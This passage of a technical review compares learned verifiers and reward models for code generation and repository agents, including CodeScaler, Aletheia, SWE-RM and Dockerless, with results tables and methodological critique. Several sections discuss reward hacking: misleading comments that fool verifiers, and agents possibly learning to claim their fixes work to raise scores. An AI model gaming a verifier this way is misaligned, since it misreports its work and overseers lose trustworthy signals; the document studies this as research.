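Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three sets of problems, with either test results or CodeScaler's scores as the reward. The table gives average pass rates in percent on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces:

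| Training problems | Model size | Before training | Test rewards | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8 billion | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder | 14 billion | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 8 billion | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode | 14 billion | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 8 billion | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder | 14 billion | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

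These figures come from the revised paper. On the project page, Zhu and colleagues report results from an earlier version, which used five benchmarks. In that version, CodeScaler improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 11.72 points, 1.82 more than the 9.9 points gained with test rewards.

The score's advantage is surprising because CodeScaler learned from test results. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the score being graded, which means the model can still learn from it when every program in a GRPO group fails.

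This only helps if the score ranks failing programs sensibly. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, so four programs with rewards of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 get the same advantages as four with 1, 4, 7 and 10. Meaningless differences in score can therefore affect training as much as meaningful ones. Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.879 for CodeScaler, but they did not measure how well it ranked programs that all fail. The AUC may also be lower on new problems, because they measured it on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote for DeepCoder problems, and the training pairs came from the same model and problems.

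A simpler way to get a graded signal is to reward the share of tests passed, but Zhu and colleagues report no run that does this. They did train a version of CodeScaler that treated programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of their tests. Used as a reward, it did slightly worse than the standard version (37.94% against 38.56%), which they attribute to bugs in the programs that passed only some of the tests.

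Poor test coverage is a more convincing explanation for KodCode and rStarCoder, where language models wrote most of the problems and tests. One rStarCoder problem is to count the ways to arrange a flowerbed, with inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9. A program that tries every arrangement passes them all, though it would run out of time on larger inputs. A reward model that learned from better tests might recognize that the program is too slow. *Code-R1* also warns that wrong tests and mismatched environments can reward incorrect programs, and *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* found that using more model-written tests improves the reward signal.

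One of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on programs labeled by KodCode's weaker tests, then used each reward on rStarCoder's problems. These are the generator's pass rates:

| Reward on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model with KodCode labels | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
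| CodeScaler, with DeepCoder labels | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

With weaker labels, the learned score did worse than the tests on two of the three benchmarks. A learned score's ability to beat a set of tests seems to depend a good deal on having better tests during training.

Coverage can't explain CodeScaler's lead on DeepCoder, where the same tests supplied the labels and the competing rewards. CodeScaler's other advantages there were that it started from a reward model already trained to score answers and learned from an entire earlier training run with tests. The 4.23-point lead for the larger model also looks unreliable. The largest part of it came from MBPP, where the 14-billion-parameter model trained on test rewards scored 75.5%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter one, so that baseline run may have gone badly.

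Zhu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the comparison first needs several runs of each kind. A fair baseline should also get as much test execution as CodeScaler used in total, including the run that produced its labels. If CodeScaler still led, a further baseline that rewards the share of tests passed would show whether the lead came from the graded signal.

### Training on problems without tests

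CodeScaler can also provide a reward for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems and added them, without tests, to the 24,000 from DeepCoder. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 24.96% to 39.60% after training on all 44,000 with CodeScaler's score as the only reward.

Most of that gain doesn't depend on the new problems. Training with CodeScaler on DeepCoder alone had already reached 38.56%, so the 20,000 problems without tests added about one point, more than half of it from CodeForces. No tests ran during this training, but tests had already been used to label programs for the DeepCoder problems, which made up over half of the set.

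The general-purpose reward model did much worse on the 44,000 problems. Its run collapsed, with responses growing very long and scores dropping, and the best version before the collapse reached 30.98%.

### Speed and accuracy at selection

Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler on best-of-8 with CURE, a method in which the generator writes eight tests for each problem and a harness runs every program on them. They describe the two methods' accuracy as comparable. Not counting the time to write the programs, CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem and CURE took 3.20, so CodeScaler was about ten times faster. But about two thirds of CURE's time went into writing the tests. If the tests already existed, CodeScaler would be only about 3.5 times faster, since its scoring took 146 seconds for 467 problems and running the tests took 517.

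It is uncertain how far CodeScaler leads the general-purpose reward model at selecting programs. One table in the paper gives CodeScaler an average of 44.15%, three points ahead, and another gives 42.88% for what appears to be the same experiment. CodeScaler also helped generators from other model families. On CodeContests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.9% with one program and 21.8% when CodeScaler chose the best of eight.

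### What matters when a verifier learns to reason

CodeScaler produces its score without writing any reasoning. Venkatkrishna and colleagues studied verifiers that reason first, and asked which parts of their training justify the compute they use. They built Aletheia, a testbed that measures the verifier alone, because training a generator with every verifier would have been slow and the results would have depended on the generator too.

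Each question in Aletheia contains a programming problem and two to five programs from the same generator, exactly one of which passes all the tests. The verifier reasons about the programs and chooses one as correct. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time. In training, the verifier receives a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The labels come from running the tests beforehand.

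The full training method used GRPO and allowed about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Venkatkrishna and colleagues then changed one part at a time. These are the average accuracies over four test sets, in percent, for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning | 42.6 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
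| Up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning | 37.8 | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| Up to 4,000 tokens, ordinary starting model | 35.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

Longer reasoning helped the larger models most. Doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens added almost 12 points for the largest model and less than 2 for the smallest. In the last row, training began from a model that gives only short explanations instead of one that had already learned to reason at length. This made little difference to the two smaller models but lowered the largest one's score by 8 points. Reasoning style may not account for all of that gap, since the starting models differ in their earlier training.

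On-policy training, in which the verifier learns from answers it has just written, mattered most for the smallest model. When trained instead with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from pairs of good and bad answers collected in advance, the smallest verifier scored 23 points lower. This was worse than guessing, partly because only 43% of its answers contained a readable verdict. The largest verifier lost less than 7 points with DPO, and training it cost about $7 per step instead of $37 with on-policy training.

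Training on incorrect answers as well as correct ones helped at every model size. RAFT, which learns only from correct answers, scored about 12 or 13 points lower at each size. When the task was to rank all the programs in a list, the gap grew with model size, and training became unstable for the larger models.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues use ranking quality to predict how well a verifier would work as a reward, but they did not train any generators to check this. In experiments with repository agents, Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers can be almost equally good at selection and still give very different results when used as rewards.

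In a test of selection on real output, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and 21 verifiers each chose one program per problem. Random choices passed 15.6% of the time, the best verifier's choices passed 24.8%, and perfect selection based on execution would have reached 26.2%. The best verifier achieved about 87% of the possible improvement over random choice. Toshniwal and colleagues' small selector achieved a much smaller share, though with different problems and generators.

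### Misleading comments and near misses

Aletheia's test sets show how the verifiers cope with programs unlike those in training. All the training questions were easy, in the sense that even the best of the wrong programs passed less than half of its tests. The accuracy of the full method, in percent, was:

| Test set | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 49.6 | 74.8 | 88.0 |
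| Programs by stronger generators | 46.1 | 67.3 | 83.7 |
| Misleading or altered code | 41.0 | 65.0 | 83.7 |
| Wrong programs that pass 70% to 90% of tests | 40.7 | 53.1 | 66.8 |

For the third set, the researchers made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. They tried a range of changes on untrained models and kept the most effective. A wrong program might include a claim that it is correct, that an experienced developer wrote it, or that it is the official solution. A correct program might get comments describing an error it doesn't contain.

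The largest verifier lost only 4 points to such changes. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it lost 15 points and the smallest verifier scored slightly below chance. A generator rewarded by a verifier could learn to exploit this weakness by writing reassuring comments. CodeScaler gave the well-commented wrong program a high score, which suggests that it may be vulnerable to this, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it with misleading comments.

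Programs that were almost correct were much harder to judge, and most of the compute-intensive training didn't help. The largest verifier scored 66.8% on them with the full method, 67.6% with DPO and 65.2% with RAFT. Only the amount of reasoning made a large difference. The version with short explanations scored 44.2%.

Real incorrect programs can be even closer to correct than the ones in these sets. Aletheia's problems have about 25 tests each, and a program that fails only one or two of them passes more than 90%, which excludes it from every set. The sets therefore leave out many bugs like the one in the second-largest-number program, which crashes only on a one-element list.

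### Whether a judge needs to know why a program failed

Both CodeScaler and Aletheia train on test outcomes and ignore the error messages. *Sifting through the Chaff* (Sun, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RankEF, which uses the messages too. RankEF is a small model trained on two tasks at once. It learned to classify a program as correct, crashing or returning the wrong output, and to write what a run would have reported, such as "expected 4, got 5". After training, it ranked programs without running them. On the APPS benchmark, its first choice was correct 31% more often, in relative terms, than CodeRanker's, which had learned only from labels.

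Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, tested whether newer small models need this extra information. They collected about 28,000 Java programs for 722 tasks, labeled them by running tests, and trained four models to answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They trained each model with and without the execution feedback, and retrained RankEF on the same data. The feedback brought no significant benefit, so the trained figures below are for labels alone, except for RankEF. They show agreement with test results on tasks kept out of training, as Cohen's kappa:

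| Judge | Parameters | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 billion | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| RankEF | 0.77 billion | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | undisclosed | 0.54 | – |

All four judges beat RankEF, but RankEF is built on an older model, so this result alone doesn't show that execution feedback is unnecessary. Comparing each model with and without the feedback gives better evidence, but only about the error messages, because every judge still learned from execution labels.

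Training made the judges stricter. Llama's false acceptance rate fell from 48% to 8%, and Gemma's from 78% to 15%, while false rejections rose for all four judges. In 60% of a sample of the best judge's false acceptances, the judge overlooked an error in the algorithm.

Crupi and colleagues then used the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to choose among ten programs written by the untrained version of the same model. The judge chose a correct program 52.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for RankEF and 37.7% for random choice. A single program from the 32-billion-parameter version passed 48.7% of the time, so the two small models together did better than one about ten times the size of either. With Gemma-3, the same approach did not match the largest model, apparently because the small model wrote similar programs and left the judge little to choose from.

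The 0.5-billion-parameter judge, which is smaller than RankEF, beat it by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the generator. Most of the advantage in selection therefore came from using a larger judge.

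## Scoring the work of repository agents: SWE-RM

A verifier can judge a contest program from the problem and the code, but a repository patch may be only a few lines long, and whether it works depends on files it doesn't show. The usual solution is to give the verifier the full record of the agent's work: the files it opened, the commands it ran, their output and the comments it wrote, followed by the final patch.

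Such a verifier runs no code itself, but the record may contain plenty of execution feedback. If the agent ran a test and got "expected 4, got 5", that line is in the verifier's input.

### What earlier verifiers relied on

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an early verifier of this kind in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 2,636 records, half of them from attempts that had passed their tests, to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. A single attempt by their agent resolved 20.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When the verifier chose among 16 attempts, the rate rose to 32.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain.

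*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar verifier with tests. The coding agent made 26 attempts at each issue. A separate testing agent wrote new tests for each issue, and the system ran them along with the repository's existing tests.

| How the system chose an attempt | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Verifier's score | 42.8% |
| Test results | 43.7% |
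| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% |

To combine the two, the system kept the attempts with the highest verifier scores, chose the one that passed the most tests, and used the score to break ties. Ties were common because, on most issues, fewer than 20% of the written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. The verifier's score rarely ties, but it can depend on the wrong things. In one case, the verifier accepted an incorrect patch and gave the most attention to the agent's own claims of success, such as "Great! The fix works."

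Most of the verifier's benefit from reading the agent's record seems to come from the agent's actions and their output, including the results of any tests it ran. Removing the agent's stated thoughts lowered the best-of-26 result from 42.8% to 41.4%, while removing everything except the patch lowered it to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the stated thoughts, but these results support a weaker conclusion.

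Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) used the same combination of verifier and written tests, which raised the resolve rate from 42.2% with one attempt to 59.0% with 16. A perfect selector would have reached 71.0% with those 16 attempts. The reward for training the DeepSWE agent still came from tests alone. Shum and colleagues wanted a verifier that could supply that reward as well as choose among attempts.

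### How SWE-RM turns YES and NO into a score

SWE-RM reads an agent's record and patch, followed by the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. It answers with a single token, YES or NO. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to these two tokens:

$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{yes}}}{e^{\ell_{yes}} + e^{\ell_{no}}}$$

Here $\ell_{yes}$ and $\ell_{no}$ are the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Two attempts that both get a YES can therefore have different scores.

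To collect training data, Shum and colleagues had agents built on Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 make more than 400,000 attempts at repository issues. About 100,000 of these attempts were usable. The labels came from each issue's fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once a developer has fixed the bug. The researchers dropped issues that no attempt had solved, because such issues often have tests that are too strict or descriptions that are too vague. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes issues that were simply hard.

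The model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

### Equal at selection, unequal as rewards

Before training the final model, Shum and colleagues compared two smaller-scale verifiers, A and B. Each learned from 20,000 records, but the records differed:

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful to failed records | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that produced the records | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
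| Sources of issues | several | one |
| Gain from selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |

Verifiers A and B perform practically the same on best-of-k, the usual measure. But when their scores were used as the reward for training an agent, the agent's resolve rate rose smoothly with verifier A, while training with verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

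A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one issue, and verifiers X and Y score them. The advantages follow from the GRPO formula:

| Test outcome | X's score | X's advantage | Y's score | Y's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| pass | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.1 | −1.26 |
| fail | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| fail | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.3 | −0.63 |

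Both verifiers select the first attempt, which is correct. Selection ignores the other three scores, but reinforcement learning uses all four. With Y's scores, training pushes the agent away from the second attempt, which passed, and towards the third, which failed.

In an appendix, Shum and colleagues connect this to AUC. Whenever an incorrect attempt scores above a correct one, training favours the wrong attempt. The share of such pairs is 1 − AUC, or about 24% for verifier A and 33% for verifier B. They add that when the top-scoring attempt is wrong, selection leaves one issue unsolved, but training gives that attempt the largest reward in its group, so the agent makes more attempts like it and the error can compound.

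However, the paper's AUC is only a rough guide to these errors. Shum and colleagues pool 32 attempts at each of 500 issues to measure it, so fewer than 1% of the pairs compare two attempts at the same issue. A verifier can improve its pooled AUC just by recognizing which issues are easy, which doesn't help in GRPO because GRPO only compares attempts at the same issue. The ranking reward in DuST is more relevant here because it counts pairs within one group.

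### Whether calibration matters by itself

The case for calibration is weaker than the case for ranking. A perfectly calibrated score does not always give the same training update, on average, as the true labels, although SWE-RM argues in its appendix that it does. If 67% of attempts at an issue succeed and a verifier scores every attempt 0.67, the verifier is perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing because all the scores are equal.

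Poor calibration can also be harmless. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave every advantage the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. The derivation in the appendix uses a simpler training rule that multiplies each update by the raw score, but the experiments used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes rewards within each group in the same way.

Uneven calibration errors can still be harmful, for example if a verifier is overconfident about one kind of wrong patch and underconfident about everything else. A high calibration error may be a sign of such unevenness. But A and B differ in both AUC and calibration, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse.

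It is also unclear why B ranked attempts so much worse. The paper's other experiments separately tested using four failed records per successful one, only Claude's records, and only B's source of issues. None of these lowered the AUC by more than 0.03, while B's AUC is 0.095 below A's.

To separate the two explanations, one could rescale B's scores to match the observed success rates without changing their order, then repeat the training. If training still collapsed, the ranking would be the cause.

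### Training size, label ratio and context length

Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on between 500 and 100,000 records and found that more data improved calibration more than selection. Selection improved up to about 25,000 records and hardly at all after that, while calibration error fell throughout, from 0.481 with 500 records to 0.137 with 25,000 and 0.067 with 100,000.

Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 records sometimes made worse choices when they had more attempts to choose from. This can happen because one badly overrated attempt is enough to spoil the choice. If a verifier gives a near-perfect score to one in 50 incorrect attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 8% among 4 incorrect attempts and about 48% among 32.

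The ratio of successful to failed records also had a much larger effect on calibration than on anything else. These are results for attempts by the larger agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max, with the total number of training records held constant:

| Successful to failed | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
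| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Shum and colleagues chose 2:1 as the best ratio overall, although 1:4 was slightly better at selection for this agent. The calibration figures are probably due in large part to a mismatch between the success rate in the verifier's training data and the agent's own. A verifier trained on eight failures for every success learns to predict failure, while Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds about two thirds of the time. If so, a verifier that is well calibrated at the start of an agent's training may become less so as the agent's success rate changes.

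Context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, had the clearest effect on selection. A verifier can't score an attempt whose record exceeds this limit, so the system can't select that attempt even if it is correct.

| Context length (tokens) | Records the verifier could score | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
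| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The figures appear to be for Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves 67.0% of issues in a single attempt. Selection with a 32,000-token context, as in the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers, therefore brought almost no improvement over that.

### Choosing among 32 attempts

The finished model improved selection for both Qwen agents much more than the earlier methods did. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified when each method chose among 32 attempts. Agentless, like the test-based part of DeepSWE, ranks patches by running model-written tests.

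| Selection method | Runs tests | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | yes | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | yes | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | no | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | no | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | no | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM raised the smaller agent's score by 10.4 points and the larger one's by 7.6. It also did best on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent outside the Qwen3-Coder family, scoring 48.8% against 44.6% for the next best method.

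Context length explains part of this lead. The SWE-Gym verifier can't have read most of the records in full, which may be why its choices were slightly worse than a single attempt. Context length doesn't explain the whole lead, because DeepSWE's verifier reads up to 76,000 tokens and reached only 66.2% with Qwen3-Coder-Max, while the version of SWE-RM limited to 64,000 tokens reached 70.6%. SWE-RM was also trained on far more records, drawn from about 170 repositories instead of 10 or 11.

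These results could not have been predicted from the AUC figures. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC was 0.776 and SWE-RM's was 0.783, yet the results of their selections differed by almost 11 points. So a verifier can select badly despite a good pooled AUC, just as verifier B selected well despite a poor one. AUC also depends on the attempts in the test set. Zeng and colleagues, who did not test SWE-RM, measured 0.667 for DeepSWE's verifier, compared with 0.732 to 0.758 in this paper.

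The test-based methods in the table had to write their own tests, so the results don't show that reading beats running tests in general. Jain and colleagues found that such tests often reject the correct patch or fail to reproduce the bug. The developers' hidden tests decided which attempts counted as resolved, so no selector could have done better than one that ran those tests.

### Adding the score to the test result

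Shum and colleagues then used SWE-RM to train an agent built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already learned from examples of agents' work. The agent made 16 attempts at each training issue. The combined reward for an attempt with score $s$ was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if it passed the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if it was unfinished} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a passing attempt earns between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1. The score can reorder attempts that have the same test result, but it can't rank a failed attempt above one that passed. The size of the scores also matters more here than when they are the only reward, because halving them would halve their influence relative to the fixed bonus of 1 for passing.

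The combined reward also lets the agent learn from issues it can't yet solve. If four attempts all fail but score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their advantages are about 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07 instead of all being zero. As with CodeScaler, this helps only if the score ranks failed attempts sensibly. SWE-RM learned to separate passes from failures, and the AUC doesn't measure how well it ranks the failures among themselves.

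On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 54.8% of issues after training with the combined reward and 51.8% after training with tests alone. When trained with the score alone, it improved faster at first than with tests, but levelled off below the result it reached with the combined reward. Shum and colleagues attribute the slower late progress to inaccurate scores. Progress may also have slowed because the agent learned to write records that score well, for instance by claiming more often that its fix worked.

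The 3-point lead amounts to 15 of the 500 issues, and the paper shows only one training run for each reward. The researchers also tested the trained agents on four other benchmarks. These cover newer issues (SWE-bench Live), other programming languages (the two multilingual sets) and command-line tasks (Terminal Bench). The results, in percent, were:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
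|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated score only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward came first in all four columns, which makes its lead more believable, although a lucky training run would affect every column. Using the score alone and using the tests alone gave results that differed by at most 1.3 points.

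The last row shows how much the results depend on the verifier. The verifier in that row was trained on only 5,000 records, all from Claude's attempts. It was about as good at selection, but the agent trained with its scores did far worse on every benchmark. Besides being "poorly calibrated", this verifier had a lower AUC.

### Supplementing tests and replacing them

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, found a benefit similar to SWE-RM's from using a model's judgment alongside tests, but without training a separate verifier. The agent's own model compared pairs of its attempts that addressed the same issue and had the same test result. It could see the correct patch while judging but not while working on the issue. In the main version, the comparisons changed the reward of a failed attempt by at most 0.15 and left the reward of a passing attempt at 1.

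After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained with both tests and judgments resolved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% for tests alone. After 270 steps, the figures were 33.2% and 31.0%. Wu and colleagues also tried random rewards of the same size for 270 steps and got 30.9%, so merely breaking ties between failed attempts didn't help, and the content of the judgments must have mattered. Shum and colleagues did not run this control.

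Wu and colleagues found no further gain from also ranking the passing attempts (33.1%), while ranking only the passing attempts gave 32.0%. The judgments seem most useful among attempts that all fail, where tests give the least information.

In SWE-RM's score-only run, only the reward was computed without execution. Tests had labelled the verifier's training data, and the agent could still run code in a sandbox, producing output that the verifier then read. A developer could use such a reward for issues that have no reliable tests, but would still need a working environment for each repository so that the agent could run code and produce the same kind of record.

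Without that environment, the record would lack much of the evidence SWE-RM learned to use. Shum and colleagues did not test this. The nearest result is from Jain and colleagues, whose verifier scored 5.2 points lower at selection when it was given only the patch. A verifier for repositories that can't run needs other evidence. The obvious candidate is the rest of the repository's code, but SWE-RM is given only the parts the agent opened.

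## Checking a patch by reading the repository: Dockerless

Zeng and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese technology company Douyin Group, built Dockerless to train coding agents on code bases that have no working test environment. It judges only the final patch, which it checks by searching the repository. Unlike SWE-RM, it ignores the record of the agent's work, so an agent can't improve its score by claiming in its messages that the fix works.

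Dockerless needs the issue, the candidate patch, and a reference patch, which is a fix already known to be correct. It can therefore be used only on issues that have such a fix. The reference patch probably contributes more to its accuracy than the search does.

### Questions, searches and a verdict

Dockerless judges a patch in three steps:

1. The model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. Each one concerns where the fix belongs, what the code should do, how to confirm that it works, or what else might break.
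2. For each question, a sub-agent (a separate run of the same model) searches the repository with read-only commands such as `find` and `grep`. Its instructions tell it to look for relevant tests first, then for the place where the error occurs. It returns a short answer with file names, line numbers and excerpts of code.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers, and outputs 1 if the candidate resolves the issue or 0 if it doesn't. The probabilities of these two tokens give a score between 0 and 1, by the same formula as in SWE-RM.

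The sub-agents can read the repository's tests but can't run them. The published prompts for the first two steps leave out the candidate patch, so the search establishes what a correct fix has to do, and only the last step compares the candidate with those requirements. This keeps the candidate from biasing the search in its favor. But if the candidate calls a function that the reference patch doesn't use, nothing directs the sub-agents to look that function up.

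To train the verifier, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-5, go through these steps on patches that already had execution labels. They kept the records in which GLM-5's verdict matched the test result and trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce them. The training set covers about 3,700 issues. They say this filter makes the verifier learn to reason its way to a verdict instead of learning from "lucky matches". This claim is too strong, because the filter checks only the verdict, and a model that guessed at random would match the tests half the time. Maimon and colleagues' filter for explained program runs had a similar weakness, but a lucky guess is much less likely when the answer is a program's exact output.

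### A correct patch that looks wrong

The paper's main example is an issue in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. When the numbers on an axis are large, matplotlib can write a shared factor such as "1e6" at the end of the axis, and this text had the wrong color. It should have the color set for the tick labels or, if that setting is "inherit", the color of the ticks themselves. The reference patch works out the color first and stores it in a variable, while the candidate does everything in one expression. In simplified form, the two fixes for the x-axis look like this:

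```python
# Reference patch
if rcParams["xtick.labelcolor"] == "inherit":
    color = rcParams["xtick.color"]
else:
    color = rcParams["xtick.labelcolor"]
self.offsetText.set(color=color)

# Candidate patch
self.offsetText.set(
    color=rcParams["xtick.color"]
    if rcParams["xtick.labelcolor"] == "inherit"
    else rcParams["xtick.labelcolor"])
```

Both versions do the same thing, and the candidate passes the tests. Dockerless gave it a score of 0.996, while a simple measure of text similarity gave it 0.468 and DeepSWE's verifier gave it 0.035. According to Zeng and colleagues, the evidence from the search confirmed that the fix covers both the x-axis and the y-axis, which have separate setup code, and handles "inherit" and explicit colors correctly.

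The example shows that Dockerless scores a patch on more than its resemblance to the reference. The search may not have been necessary, though, because a careful reader could learn most of this from the reference patch. The paper doesn't report the score Dockerless would have given this patch without its questions.

### How much the search adds

Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless on 500 patches for SWE-bench Verified and 276 for Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers other programming languages. Half of the patches in each set were correct according to the hidden tests. The table gives the AUC of Dockerless and seven of the eight judges they compared it with, multiplied by 100:

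| Verifier | Trained as a verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | yes | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| GLM-5 | no | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | no | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 69.4 | 58.5 |
| DeepSWE verifier | yes | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym verifier | yes | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Gym verifier | yes | 61.0 | 53.7 |

The paper emphasizes its verifier's 14.3-point lead over DeepSWE's, the best of the earlier trained verifiers. But the earlier verifiers, such as the one by Jain and colleagues, were trained to judge an agent's record without a reference patch, and the paper doesn't say whether they were given one in this test. If they weren't, only the paper's own verifier had access to a correct answer.

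The four general-purpose models did have the reference patch. Each received the issue and both patches in a single prompt, without repository access, so the 5.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 better measures what Dockerless adds.

Even this comparison may favor Dockerless, because it produced a graded score while the general models answered only 0 or 1. If the researchers computed the AUC from those answers, every pair of patches with the same answer was a tie, which counts as half. In the earlier example with four programs, the AUC was 0.75. The same judge would have had an AUC of 0.5 if it had reported only whether each score was above 0.5. Using the general models' token probabilities as scores would have removed this difference, where providers make them available.

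Another experiment isolates the search. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of questions and measured the AUC on the SWE-bench Verified patches:

| Questions | AUC × 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 81.0 |
| 6 | 79.6 |
| 8 | 80.3 |

With no questions, the model answers from the issue and the two patches, without searching the repository. It already scores 2.4 AUC points above GPT-5.4, which had the same information, and 11.6 above DeepSWE's verifier. Searching the repository adds 2.7 points, less than a fifth of the total lead over DeepSWE's verifier that the paper emphasizes. With 500 patches, an AUC near 80 has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparisons between settings are more precise because they use the same patches, but the dip at six questions suggests that differences of about a point are noise.

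The search may have helped indirectly, since training on records that included searches could have improved the model's judgment even when it doesn't search. Checking this would have required training a second verifier on verdicts alone. The test also covered only SWE-bench Verified, which consists of well-known Python projects. Search could matter more in a private code base that the model has never seen.

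### Training an agent with the score

Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless in two stages of training a coding agent, which also started as Qwen3.5-9B. In the first stage, the agent made 16,000 attempts at repository issues in a plain Ubuntu image that held the repository's files but not its dependencies. Dockerless scored the patches, and the agent learned to imitate the 4,000 attempts with the highest scores. In the second stage, the agent made eight attempts at each issue, and GRPO reinforced the better ones, using the average of two Dockerless scores as the reward.

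The final evaluation took place in complete environments, where the agent could run code and hidden tests decided the outcome. These are the resolve rates in percent:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Imitation: all 16,000 attempts | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Imitation: 4,000 at random | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Imitation: 4,000 made in full environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |
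| Imitation: 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
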